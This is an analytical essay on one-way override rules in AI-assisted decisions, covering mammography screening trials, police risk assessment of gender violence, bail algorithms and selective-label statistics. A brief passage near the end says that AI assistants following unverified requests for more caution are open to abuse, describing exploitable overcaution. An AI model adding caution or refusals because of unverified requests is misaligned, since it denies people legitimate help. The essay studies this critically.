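After statistical adjustment, PRAIM found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

Eisemann and colleagues then modelled a programme in which nobody reads the images tagged normal. Cancer detection was still 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls were 15.0% lower. Compared with AI-supported screening in which radiologists read every image, this programme would miss about one more cancer and avoid almost 100 recalls for every 20,000 women. It would also cut radiologists' reading by 57%.

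The human check on normal-tagged images therefore added very little. If we count only needless recalls against it, the check was worthwhile only if a missed cancer is more than 94 times as bad as a needless recall. Some people would accept that ratio, since finding a cancer early can save a life. But radiologists also read about 7,700 normal-tagged examinations for each cancer they found, which took each of the two readers about 84 hours at the 39-second average that PRAIM measured.

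Needless recalls can also contribute to missed cancers later. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of more than 3.5 million American screenings. In that analysis, 77% of women returned for later screening after a correct all-clear, compared with 61% after a false alarm that led to an early follow-up scan.

The check might find more cancers if radiologists did not see the tag first. The AI also ran in the background on examinations that radiologists read without the AI software, and it classified 107,164 of them as normal. Radiologists found 25 cancers among these, or 0.23 per 1,000, compared with 0.13 per 1,000 among normal-tagged examinations in the AI group. At the higher rate, they would have found 36 cancers in the AI group's normal-tagged examinations instead of 20. The difference is only just larger than chance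 would usually produce, and some radiologists in the comparison group had seen the tag before switching software. Radiologists recalled slightly more of the normal-tagged women in the AI group, so the tag did not simply make them reluctant to recall women.

An experiment gives a stronger reason to suspect that the tag matters. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a test with 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the AI had missed a cancer. On those 14, radiologists had a sensitivity of 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Eye tracking suggested that radiologists searched less thoroughly when the AI had marked nothing. If screening programmes show radiologists the "normal" tag, the human check may be weakest on images where the AI has missed a cancer.

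### Trying it in Spain

A trial in Córdoba, Spain, directly tested letting AI automatically classify examinations as normal. Elías-Cabot and colleagues assessed the examinations of 31,301 women in two ways, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. In the first, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the second, the AI classified 19,917 low-risk examinations as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The first method found 198 cancers and the second found 228.

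Eleven cancers were in examinations that nobody would have read under the second method. Nine were in tomosynthesis examinations, which combine X-rays from several angles into a three-dimensional image, and two were in ordinary mammograms. Calculated from the workload figures in Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, the rates are about 1.0 cancer per 1,000 unread tomosynthesis examinations and 0.19 per 1,000 unread ordinary mammograms. The rate for ordinary mammograms is close to the 0.23 per 1,000 that radiologists found in PRAIM without the AI software. These counts are small, but they suggest that a programme should test the human check separately for each type of image before dropping it.

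Recalls rose by 14.8% in the Spanish trial, whereas PRAIM's model had predicted a fall of 15.0%. The model assumed that radiologists would make the same decisions as before on the images they still read. In Spain, radiologists using the AI recalled enough additional women from the higher-risk group to outweigh any recalls avoided by leaving images unread. The recall rate must have failed the trial's standard for being no worse than ordinary screening, as OncoDaily reports, because the standard allowed a rise of only 5%. Allegretto reports that the rate met the standard.

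### AI that can only add recalls

Other programmes have used AI only to look for cancers that radiologists missed. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes a Hungarian screening service where two radiologists first read every examination without AI. If they decided against a recall but the AI flagged the images as suspicious, another radiologist reviewed them and could recall the woman. The AI could not cancel a recall. Its contribution is easy to measure because the first two radiologists had already made their decision.

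De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* that a service in Aberdeen, Scotland, used the same arrangement in 2023. The table compares both with the AI-only cases from Lehnen and colleagues.

| Study | Women | Cases only the AI found suspicious | Additional recalls | Additional cancers | Needless recalls per additional cancer |
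|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and colleagues, routine use | 15,953 | 1,186 | 48 | 11 | 3.4 |
| de Vries and colleagues | 10,889 | 1,345 | 55 | 11 | 4.0 |
| Lehnen and colleagues | 15,356 | 861 | 149 | 10 | 13.9 |

The number of additional cancers was almost the same in all three studies, but the German programme recalled about three times as many women to find them. Much of the difference comes from the human review, in which the German conference recalled 17% of the women the AI had picked out, while reviewers in Hungary and Scotland recalled about 4%. A one-way check can therefore add few needless recalls if someone else has to confirm the cases it flags. But strict reviewers may have dismissed some real cancers, and none of these studies followed women for long enough to find out.

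The results also depend on the AI's threshold. Ng and colleagues calculated what would have happened in routine use if the AI had flagged only the 457 most suspicious of its 1,186 cases. The reviewers would have found ten of the 11 cancers with 24 additional recalls instead of 48. Reviewing the other 729 cases led to the other 24 recalls and found one more cancer.

In Aberdeen, a conference-like review had already decided not to recall four of the 11 women with additional cancers. So an AI that can only add recalls can correct reviewers who wrongly dismiss a colleague's suspicion, as well as radiologists who see nothing suspicious.

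De Vries and colleagues also simulated replacing the second radiologist with the AI whenever it agreed with the first that a woman did not need a recall. With one setting of the AI, this would have reduced recalls by 12.2% and reading by 37% without missing any cancer that ordinary screening had found. Adding the AI's check on missed cancers would have returned recalls almost to their original level and raised detection by 10.4%. As in PRAIM's model, they assumed that radiologists would not change how they read.

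### Safeguard reviews in the United States

In the US, usually only one radiologist reads each examination, so a second look could add more than it does in Europe. Louis, Wakelin and colleagues (2026), in *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow*, studied a "safeguard review" at 109 sites. An AI first marked suspicious areas for the radiologist. If the radiologist did not recall a woman whom the AI rated as high risk, a breast specialist looked at the images. If the specialist also found them suspicious, the two discussed them and the radiologist made the final decision.

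Specialists reviewed 8% of the 208,891 examinations. Compared with an earlier period without the AI, detection rose from 4.6 to 5.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations and recalls rose from 10.6% to 11.1%, or about six extra recalls for each extra cancer detected. The researchers could not separate the effect of the review from that of the AI's marks, which radiologists saw from the start. Most of the researchers worked for or held shares in DeepHealth, which makes the system.

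The gains were mainly among general radiologists. McCabe, Louis and colleagues (2025), in *Multistage AI-Driven Workflow Improves General Radiologist Screening Mammography Performance*, analysed largely the same examinations and found that these radiologists' detection rate rose from 3.76 to 4.99 per 1,000. Hall (2026), in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*, reports that their recall rate also rose, from 9.06% to 10.4%, and that detection by breast specialists did not change significantly. An editorial published with the study questioned whether the safeguard review was efficient. If only general radiologists benefit, clinics could avoid many reviews by limiting the check to examinations those radiologists read.

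### How far to trust PRAIM's results

In PRAIM, radiologists chose which software to use for each examination, so women were not randomly assigned to AI or ordinary screening. Some radiologists read the normal-tagged images in the AI software, then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more cancers in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues discovered the problem during the study and changed their analysis to give most weight to examinations that could plausibly have ended up in either group.

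The adjustment made a large difference. Before it, the AI group had a higher recall rate, 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4, and detected only slightly more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 compared with 6.0. The adjusted figures are more believable, and they held up under other methods. But the claim that AI found more cancers without more recalls depends on adjusting correctly for the radiologists' choices. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, the company that makes the AI.

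The researchers have not yet reported interval cancers, which appear between a clear result and the next screening. Without that data, nobody knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected, or among the normal-tagged images that neither radiologist found suspicious. The AI therefore missed at least 20 cancers, which radiologists found in the normal-tagged group.

A randomised Swedish trial has such data, but it used AI differently, to decide whether one or two radiologists would read each examination and to mark suspicious areas. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that this increased cancer detection by 29%. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. These rates are reassuring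 about safety, but interval cancers fell by only 12%, so many of the additional cancers found at screening would not have caused symptoms before the next round.

Some of the additional cancers might never have caused symptoms. Finding such a cancer is called overdiagnosis, and Wang and colleagues cite estimates of its frequency in breast screening that range from about 10% to more than 50%. It is a particular concern in PRAIM because ductal carcinoma in situ accounted for about 0.6 of the one additional cancer per 1,000 women. In this condition, abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. Detection of invasive cancers rose by 7.8%, which could be due to chance. Detection of grade 3 invasive cancers, the fastest-growing kind, fell from 0.8 to 0.6 per 1,000, but with so many subgroups, one such result could easily be due to chance too.

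Overdiagnosis makes the alerts look less valuable than their 38% yield suggests. If half of the 204 cancers would never have caused harm, the alerts led to 102 useful diagnoses, 337 needless recalls and 102 women who may have had unnecessary surgery or other treatment. Needless treatment is much worse than a needless recall, so counting needless recalls as the only harm would overstate the case for a check that can only add recalls.

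## How does a one-way rule hide the opposite error?

When breast screening recalls a woman needlessly, follow-up tests soon reveal the error by finding no cancer. Needless police protection usually goes undetected. If officers leave a woman unprotected and her former partner attacks her, the mistake is obvious. But if they protect her and nothing happens, the file looks the same whether the protection worked or she was never in danger.

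Detention hides the error more thoroughly. A defendant who waits for trial in jail cannot miss a court date or commit a crime in the community, so nothing can show that the judge was wrong to detain them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that bail decisions therefore hide the outcomes that risk tools are meant to predict.

In the example of 10,000 women, suppose that protection always works. Allowing protective overrides cuts the number of attacks from 200 to 60 but raises the number of needless protections from 900 to 2,520. The ministry can count the attacks, but it cannot tell which 940 of the 3,460 protected women needed protection, because none of them came to harm. The rule would look like a success however the two errors are weighted, even if an attack counts as only five times as bad as a needless protection, in which case the rule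 does more harm than good.

A two-way rule would provide some of the missing evidence. Officers would remove protection from the 960 women whom only the program rates unsafe. Of these women, 240 would be attacked, and the ministry would learn that the other 720 were safe without protection. Under a one-way rule like VioGén's, all 960 keep their protection, and the ministry does not find out how many needed it.

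Some precautions hide the error better than others. A recall or a home visit gathers information, so it tends to expose false alarms. Patrols and detention prevent the harm itself, which removes the evidence that would show whether they were necessary.

### Selective labels

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, gave this difficulty its name. A label is the outcome that a model learns to predict, and labels are selective when people's earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. In bail data, each case has a file x and a decision, but the outcome is known only if the judge released the defendant. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) sets the problem up in this way and adds features that influenced the decision but are missing from the data. A model trained on released defendants learns

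P(misconduct | x, released)

but a judge deciding whom to release needs P(misconduct | x).

Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. In court, the judge hears that 60 of them have steady jobs, information that is not in the files. If released, 10% of those 60 and 40% of the others would commit misconduct, so the true rate is 22%. The judge releases the 60 and detains the rest. A model trained only on the released defendants estimates the risk at 10%. If the developers instead count every detained defendant as having committed misconduct, the estimate is 46%.

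Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, warn that ignoring such unrecorded facts leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations. They note that several existing methods assume past decisions depended only on recorded information, an assumption that is rarely safe when a judge has met the defendant.

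Selective labels also make it easier to test proposals for more caution than proposals for less caution. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working for a small-loans company that wanted to compare an algorithm with its loan officers. If an officer had approved a loan that the algorithm would have refused, the company could check whether the borrower had repaid. It could not check the loans that the algorithm would have approved but an officer had refused, because those loans were never made. Similarly, police records can show that some unprotected women should have had protection, but not that some protected women could have done without it.

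### Verification bias

In medical research, the hidden errors are usually missed cases rather than false alarms. Doctors recommend a biopsy for prostate cancer only if a blood test is above some threshold, so researchers learn which high results were false alarms but know little about cancers among men with low results. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that this verification bias makes a test's sensitivity look too high and its specificity too low.

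For police protection, the bias is reversed. The table uses the program from the 10,000-case example. In each of the last two columns, researchers know every outcome in one group and a random tenth of the outcomes in the other.

| | True value | Outcomes known mainly after an alarm (medical tests) | Outcomes known mainly without an alarm (police protection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 97.6% | 28.6% |
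| Specificity | 90% | 47.4% | 98.9% |

The program really misses 20% of the women in danger, but in the last column it seems to miss 71% and to raise almost no false alarms. A ministry that believed these figures would lower the cut-off.

The statisticians Colin Begg and Robert Greenes proposed a correction in 1983. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes how researchers calculate the share of verified patients with a given test result who have the disease, then apply it to unverified patients with the same result. In the police example, the program rated 1,700 women unsafe. Researchers know what happened without protection to 170 of them, and 80 of those 170 were attacked. Applying that share to the other 1,530 adds 720 women in danger and brings the estimated sensitivity back to 80%.

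Correcting for verification bias works only if the verified cases resemble the unverified ones and there are enough of them. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* reports simulations in which such corrections failed when a test missed few cases. Suppose 1,000 patients take a test with the program's accuracy, and it misses 20 cancers among 830 negative results. If doctors verify a random tenth of those results, about one time in eight they will find no cancer, and the corrected sensitivity will then be 100%. If nobody in a group has a known outcome, as when every woman above a cut-off has protection, there are no data from which to calculate a correction for that group.

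Researchers often overlook verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites one review that found the bias, unrecognised by the studies' own authors, in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, and another that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major journals.

### Apple tasting

*Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) studies learning when only one of two choices brings feedback. The learner receives apples one at a time and either tastes or discards each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out what an apple was like only by tasting it. Leaving a woman unprotected corresponds to tasting, and protecting her corresponds to discarding.

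A learner who wrongly believes that green apples are rotten will discard every green apple and never discover the mistake. The remedy is to taste some of them anyway, at random. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, summarise the guarantee that Helmbold and his co-authors proved. Take a method that, if it learned the truth about every apple, would taste at most M₊ rotten apples and discard at most M₋ good ones. With T apples and feedback only from tasting, a randomised version of it makes an expected number of mistakes of at most

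M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

To see where the second term comes from, suppose the learner tastes a share p of the apples it would otherwise discard. At worst these are all rotten, which adds pT mistakes. The learner wrongly discards 1/p apples on average before it discovers each wrong belief, which adds at most M₋/p mistakes. The total is smallest when p = √(M₋/T), where it equals 2√(T × M₋). With 10,000 apples and an M₋ of 4, the learner should taste 2% of the apples it distrusts and can expect at most 400 extra mistakes. If it never tasted them, it could discard thousands of good apples.

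The formula counts both mistakes equally. If tasting a rotten apple is 20 times as bad as discarding a good one, p falls to about 0.45%, and each wrong belief lasts an average of 224 discarded good apples instead of 50. The worse the dangerous error is, the fewer tests a ministry can justify, and the longer its needless caution lasts.

Some of these mistakes are unavoidable when a learner can find out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. Suppose there are endless varieties of apple. If exactly one variety is rotten, the learner can taste everything and make a single mistake. But if exactly one is good, Raman and colleagues show that the expected number of mistakes in the worst case grows with the square root of the number of apples offered, whatever method the learner uses. With full feedback, the learner would need to make only one mistake in either case.

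The tests do not have to be random. Chase and Mehalel (2024), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, prove that if an accurate rule exists and a randomised method can learn it, a non-random method can too, with a slightly weaker guarantee. A ministry that objects to lotteries could therefore choose test cases by a fixed procedure, but some women would still go without protection. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, let the learner choose the order of the cases, as a company does when it decides which applicants to interview. For some problems, the number of mistakes then grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of cases. But no rule predicts violence perfectly, and without a perfect rule, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best available rule can still grow with the square root of the number of cases.

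### How retraining makes a system more cautious

Many systems learn from the outcomes of their own decisions. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a loop in which a decision-maker deploys a model and sees outcomes only for the people it accepts. The obvious way to train the next model is on those people alone, which means training it on a sample the old model selected.

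Random variation can then make the system steadily more cautious. Suppose 500 women a year have the same score and a true risk of 4%, just below the break-even probability of 4.8% at a cost ratio of 20 to 1. Police leave them unprotected, and the ministry re-estimates their risk each year from the previous year's attacks. In about one year in five, chance produces 24 or more attacks, which pushes the estimate above the break-even probability. The ministry then protects the whole group, so it sees no further outcomes and never revises the estimate. This has about a 70% chance of happening within five years and a 90% chance within ten.

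An estimate that is too low gets corrected, because the women remain unprotected and the ministry keeps seeing what happens to them. Pooling several years of data would slow the upward drift in estimates, but one bad early year could still leave a group's estimate stuck too high.

The drift is faster if developers record every precaution as a case of true danger. Suppose 10,000 women fall into five equal groups with true risks of 8%, 4%, 2%, 1% and 0.5%, and the program at first protects only the 8% group. Officers pay most attention to borderline cases, so they raise the levels of 5% of the women in the riskiest unprotected group, choosing them no better than chance. The developers record those women as having been in true danger and retrain the program.

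| Retraining | True risk in the borderline group | Recorded risk | Women protected afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 8.8% | 4,000 |
| 2 | 2% | 6.9% | 6,000 |
| 3 | 1% | 6.0% | 8,000 |
| 4 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 10,000 |

Each step looks justified because the recorded risk is always above 4.8%. But the last step protects 1,990 women needlessly to prevent ten attacks, or 199 for each attack, although the ministry considers an attack only 20 times as bad as a needless protection. A two-way rule alone would not fix this, but it would provide some real outcomes from women whose levels officers lowered. VioGén's program does not retrain itself, but its developers would start the same process if they revised its weights by treating officers' final levels as the truth.

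### When only refused people appeal

Appeals can hide errors in the other direction. Suppose a health insurer approves 9,000 treatments, 450 of them wrongly, and refuses 1,000, 100 of them wrongly. Half of the wrongly refused patients appeal and win, but no patient appeals an approval. The record then contains 50 errors, all of them refusals, and the insurer looks too strict. It may be, if a wrongful refusal is more than 4.5 times as bad as a wrongful approval. But a regulator who relied on appeals would not know there were wrongful approvals to weigh against the refusals.

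D'Amour's lender had the opposite problem. Defaults revealed its wrongful approvals, but nothing revealed its wrongful refusals. He notes that the visible errors mostly cost the lender money, while the hidden ones mostly harmed applicants. Appeals would have revealed some of the wrongful refusals. An insurer that hears mainly from refused patients would learn more by auditing a random sample of approvals.

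### The Dane County bail trial

A trial at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows how researchers can compare both kinds of error without releasing anyone at random. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that someone will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula then recommends either cash bail or release on a signature. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases. The judge decided every case but saw the recommendation in only half of them, chosen at random.

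Nobody can count the needless bail decisions in either half. But needless bail decisions equal all bail decisions minus those for people who would have offended if released. If a missed offence is r times as bad as needless bail, the total cost is therefore

(r + 1) × missed offences + bail decisions − people who would offend if released

The last number is unknown, but random assignment makes it about the same in both halves, so the researchers can compare the halves without it. They only need to count bail decisions and offences by people released on a signature.

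A ministry could compare a one-way rule with a two-way rule in the same way, by randomly assigning police stations to one or the other and counting protected women and attacks on unprotected women. In the 10,000-case example at 20 to 1, the formula gives 21 × 200 + 1,700 − 1,000 = 4,900 for the program alone, the same total as before. If protection often fails, the ministry would also have to compare attacks on protected women.

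In Dane County, the judge required cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the algorithm's recommendation and 25.6% with it, and the error rates did not differ significantly. Splitting the cases by what the algorithm recommended gave similar results, so there was no clear sign that the judge knew when to overrule it.

Researchers can only estimate a range for how the algorithm would have performed alone. The judge required bail from 89 people whom the algorithm had recommended releasing on a signature, a recommendation the judge hadn't seen. Anywhere from none to all of them might have offended if released that way. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrowed the range by combining both halves of the trial, and found that the algorithm alone would have imposed more needless bail than the judge. Llama 3, a language model given the same information, was also harsher than the judge.

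The judge's decisions were clearly better than the algorithm's only if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed offence. For anyone who considers the missed offence worse, as someone who writes a one-way rule would, the data don't show which was better. The results are also interim, covering about 40% of the cases in the trial. Some people who had to post bail paid it and were released.

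### Other ways to find needless caution

The most direct method is to relax some cautious decisions at random. Suppose the ministry withdraws protection from 500 women whose estimated risk is 6%. If an attack counts 20 times as much as a needless protection, the 30 expected attacks count for 600 units, and avoiding 470 needless protections offsets all but 130 of them. The net loss is small because the women are close to the break-even probability, but it still includes 30 attacks. The result would also be inconclusive, since 30 attacks in 500 cases are consistent with a true risk anywhere from about 4.2% to 8.4%, a range that includes the break-even probability. If the true risk were 1%, there would be about five attacks, few enough to show that the program was badly wrong. Random relaxation is therefore better for finding large errors than for adjusting a cut-off.

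Agencies can also compare reviewers who differ in strictness, as Kleinberg and co-authors did in a 2018 study of bail judges. Lakkaraju's team calls its version of this method "contraction". Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, of whom 18 commit misconduct, and a stricter judge with similar cases releases 80, of whom 14 do. An algorithm picks the ten people it rates riskiest among the lenient judge's 90, and according to the records, six of them committed misconduct. Detaining those ten would have left 80 people released, of whom 12 committed misconduct, two fewer than under the stricter judge.

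Contraction deprives nobody of protection or liberty, but it can test only decisions stricter than the most lenient reviewer's. Under a one-way rule, no officer is more lenient than the program, so the method can show whether officers raise too many levels, but not whether the program's own levels are too high.

Economists also use differences between judges to estimate how detention affects people. They usually assume that a strict judge would detain anyone whom a lenient judge detains, or at least that stricter judges are generally more likely to detain each defendant. Mungan (2026), in *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design*, shows that these assumptions can fail when judges differ in skill. Suppose 20 of 100 defendants are dangerous. A skilled judge who is wrong about 10% of the dangerous defendants and 10% of the others detains 26 people, and a weaker judge who is wrong about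 30% of each group detains 38. The weaker judge looks stricter but detains only 70% of the dangerous defendants, compared with 90% for the skilled judge. Such failures can make detention appear to have the opposite of its real effect, and researchers can rarely detect them because they do not see what another judge would have decided in the same case.

Blind second opinions are safer than withdrawing protection. Officers could assess a sample of protected women without seeing the program's level, and the ministry could count how often they disagree with it. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes using consistent expert judgment to fill in some of the missing outcomes. In the 10,000-case example, a woman whom the program rates unsafe has a 25% risk if one officer rates her safe, 11.1% if two do and 4.5%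 if three do. Only the last figure is below break-even at 20 to 1. These figures assume that the officers' errors are independent. If all three trust the same false reassurance, their agreement is much weaker evidence that she is safe.

Where none of this is possible, an agency can still publish a range. If it knows nothing more about 300 protected women, the number who needed protection could be anywhere from 0 to 300. That range is correct but may be too wide to guide a decision. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives ranges for cases where a judge saw information that the algorithm lacks. It gets exact answers only by assuming that, among people with the same recorded facts, the missing outcomes resemble the known ones.

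### When random relaxation would be wrong

Withdrawing patrols at random risks the lives of women who may gain nothing from the experiment, whereas a lender that approves a few risky loans at random mostly risks its own money. Random withdrawal is very hard to justify if there is specific evidence of danger or if the women have not agreed. Small, reversible changes, such as replacing a weekly visit with a phone call, are easier to defend when professionals disagree about whether the visit helps.

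Scarcity sometimes allows a fair test without extra harm. If police have 50 patrols for 80 women with the same risk, 30 will go without one anyway. Choosing those 30 by lot would let the ministry compare the two groups. Agencies can also compare regions that adopt a new rule at different times, or similar people who fall just above and just below a cut-off.

Another substitute, used in medicine, is a weaker check for people who should not undergo the definitive one. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 of them had an angiogram, the standard test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether signs of a clot appeared later. Police could similarly look for signs of danger that can appear even when a woman is protected, such as threatening messages or attempts to find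 out where she lives.

A ministry can also learn by adding protection at random. Suppose it gives patrols to a random half of a large group of low-rated women, and attacks among them fall from 4% to 2%, so patrols prevent about half of attacks. Suppose also that 3% of women at a higher level are attacked despite the same patrols. If patrols work equally well for them, about 6% would have been attacked without patrols. If preventing an attack is worth 20 times what protection costs, patrols that prevent half of attacks are worth their cost only when the risk without them is above 10%. Since 6% is below that, the ministry would have evidence that these women's level was too high, without having withdrawn protection from anyone.

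## How can a one-way rule be exploited or drift toward ever more caution?

A ministry that cannot see its needless protections may also fail to notice that their number is growing. Under a one-way rule, any review, complaint or worried official can add caution, and sometimes nobody can remove it, so caution can ratchet upward. This sometimes happens by accident, but it can also suit people who want the extra caution for their own purposes.

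### Repeated review

Suppose an officer who reviews the case of a woman in no danger raises her level by mistake 5% of the time. If ten officers review the case in turn, their mistakes are independent and nobody may undo a raise, the chance that she ends up at a higher level is

1 − 0.95^10 = 40%

Her final level is the highest that anyone has chosen, so it depends on the most worried reviewer, not the typical one.

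More reviews also find more women in danger. Suppose police have rated 1,000 women low risk, 20 of them are in danger, and each review finds 30% of those not yet found. Ten reviews would find 19 of the 20 and needlessly raise the ratings of 393 other women. The first review needlessly raises about eight women's ratings for each woman in danger it finds, the fourth about 20, and the tenth about 128. If missing an attack is 20 times as bad as protecting a woman needlessly, the ministry should stop after three reviews. But a ministry that counts only missed cases would keep adding reviews, because each one reduces that count.

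Real reviewers often read the same file and make the same mistakes, so later reviews will raise the risk level for fewer additional women but also find less new danger. A review after a new threat is more useful than rereading the same file. Follow-up forms in VioGén can still lower a risk level, so the system is not a complete ratchet.

### Blame

Officials may add caution to protect themselves. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a person who receives an algorithm's recommendation and then makes the decision. Needless caution costs c_I and a missed danger costs c_II. If the person overrules a cautious recommendation and harm follows, the person also suffers a personal penalty, Δ_II, such as an audit or a lawsuit. The person therefore overrules caution only if the probability of harm is at most

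c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II)

If needless protection has a weight of 1 and too little protection a weight of 20, the risk threshold for lowering protection is 4.8% without a penalty and 2.4% with a penalty of 20. With the penalty, an officer who was free to lower levels and estimated a woman's risk at 3% would leave her needless protection in place.

People are usually penalized less for being too cautious than for not being cautious enough. As McLaughlin and Spiess point out, a doctor who orders an unnecessary test may have to answer to an insurer but is unlikely to face a malpractice suit, and nobody sees how well a rejected job applicant would have done. This imbalance could be one reason US federal probation officers so rarely lowered a level.

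In the model, a larger penalty makes people follow recommendations more often but never improves the results. In some settings, giving any recommendation leads to worse decisions than giving none.

A ban on relaxing overrides has the same effect as a penalty so large that nobody would overrule caution. We can use one of the paper's examples to calculate how much the ban adds to the total loss from errors. The person and the algorithm each see a different random number between 0 and 1, and harm follows if the two add up to at least 1. The algorithm recommends caution when its own number is above one half. If missed danger and needless caution are equally bad, the ban raises the total loss by 50%. If a missed danger is 20 times as bad, the ban raises it by only 2.5%, because the person would rarely have overruled caution anyway.

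McLaughlin and Spiess advise designers to give a recommendation less often if people are too reluctant to overrule it, though they prove this in general only for small penalties. In the example with a ban where both errors are equally bad, the algorithm should recommend caution only when its number is above two thirds, which cuts the extra loss from 50% to 33%. They also suggest giving a neutral answer in uncertain cases, so that there is no recommendation to overrule. They prove that an algorithm with a neutral option can always do at least as well as the person or the algorithm alone. VioGén could similarly rate the clear cases and leave the rest to officers.

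A one-way rule protects officers from blame for keeping a level they had no power to lower, but it may expose them to blame for not raising one. After an attack on a woman with a low rating, critics can ask, as the Council of State's dissenting members did after the killing in 2016, why the officer did not raise it. This second kind of blame is missing from the model, where a person who follows a recommendation not to act suffers no penalty.

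### Outsiders who trigger caution on purpose

When a complaint is enough to trigger caution, people can exploit the rule with false complaints, as has happened on online platforms. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a complaint can get material removed quickly, but the person who posted it has to go through a slow counter-notice process to restore it. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) describes a false notice that briefly suppressed an article about a search-marketing firm. *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world* (Waugh, 2026) reports that Google has removed thousands of articles from its search results after spurious requests.

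People who send these notices need little evidence. In *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case*, Gedlu (2026) reports that a federal court in Massachusetts accepted notices based on a sincere belief that someone had infringed copyright, even if the belief was unreasonable and self-serving. Gedlu writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represents the news site that lost and plans to appeal.

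False complaints can also come from organised groups. Meta (2021) removed a network of accounts in Vietnam for mass reporting, which it defines as coordinated abuse of its reporting systems to get accounts or content wrongly taken down. The network targeted activists who had criticised the government, and its members submitted hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints, according to Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam’s government*.

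People may even pay others to file complaints. Van der Sar's *Copyright-Strike-for-Hire* describes a lawsuit in which one Miami publisher of dog photo books accuses another of hiring a contractor to file false copyright notices against it. The contractor allegedly offered to withdraw the notices and name his client if the accusing publisher took its pages down for 30 hours so that he could collect his fee.

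Although these complaints don't override an algorithm, they are also one-way, since a stranger can use them to get a post removed but not to keep one up. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 honest reports a month, of which 80% are correct. If leaving up a harmful post is twice as bad as removing a lawful one, the platform should remove a post when the report has more than a 33% chance of being correct. If a hostile group adds 4,000 false reports, only 16% of all reports are correct, and automatically removing every reported post does more harm than good.

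A platform can limit false complaints by treating a coordinated campaign as one complaint, penalising people who lie, and quickly restoring posts that were wrongly removed. Penalties may also deter honest people who are unsure of their case. AI assistants that follow unverified requests for more caution are open to similar abuse.

In police protection, people who want less caution are usually the greater danger. A violent man has a strong motive to persuade an officer that he has moved away or made peace with his partner. A ban on overrides that reduce protection makes such lies useless unless they change an answer on the form. This risk of deception is a better argument for a one-way rule than the relative harm of too little and too much caution alone, because it is a reason to distrust reassuring information in particular.

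### Working around the rule

People who aren't allowed to lower a risk level may alter the answers used to calculate it. In the 2016 version of VioGén, the cut-off between low and medium was about 22 points. Suppose a woman scores 24 and the officer thinks this is too high. The officer isn't allowed to lower her level directly, but marking a three-point indicator as "not present" would reduce the score to 21 and the level to low. This would have the same effect as a relaxing override without leaving a record of one, and it would put a false answer into the data that developers later use. A ministry could look for this by checking whether unusually many scores fall just below a cut-off.

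Developers who expect officers to add protection may also compensate by making the program less cautious, and the program alone may then miss more attacks than the limit allows. Officials may discount warnings they know are inflated. Nichols and Zeckhauser expected policymakers to do this with worst-case estimates of cancer risk, and thought it would make policy less consistent.

Nobody can reliably correct for the inflation without knowing how large it is. Nichols and Zeckhauser cite an analysis of perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, that tried two assumptions for each of three factors. The highest risk estimate was 35,000 times the lowest.

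### When should a ministry limit officers' discretion?

Economists study this question as a problem of delegation, which Bengt Holmström introduced in 1977. A principal, such as a ministry, lets a better-informed but biased agent, such as an officer, choose from a permitted set of decisions. If the agent always wants somewhat more than the principal does, a common solution is to let the agent choose freely up to a cap. If the agent wants less, the equivalent is a floor. A one-way rule sets that floor at the program's result.

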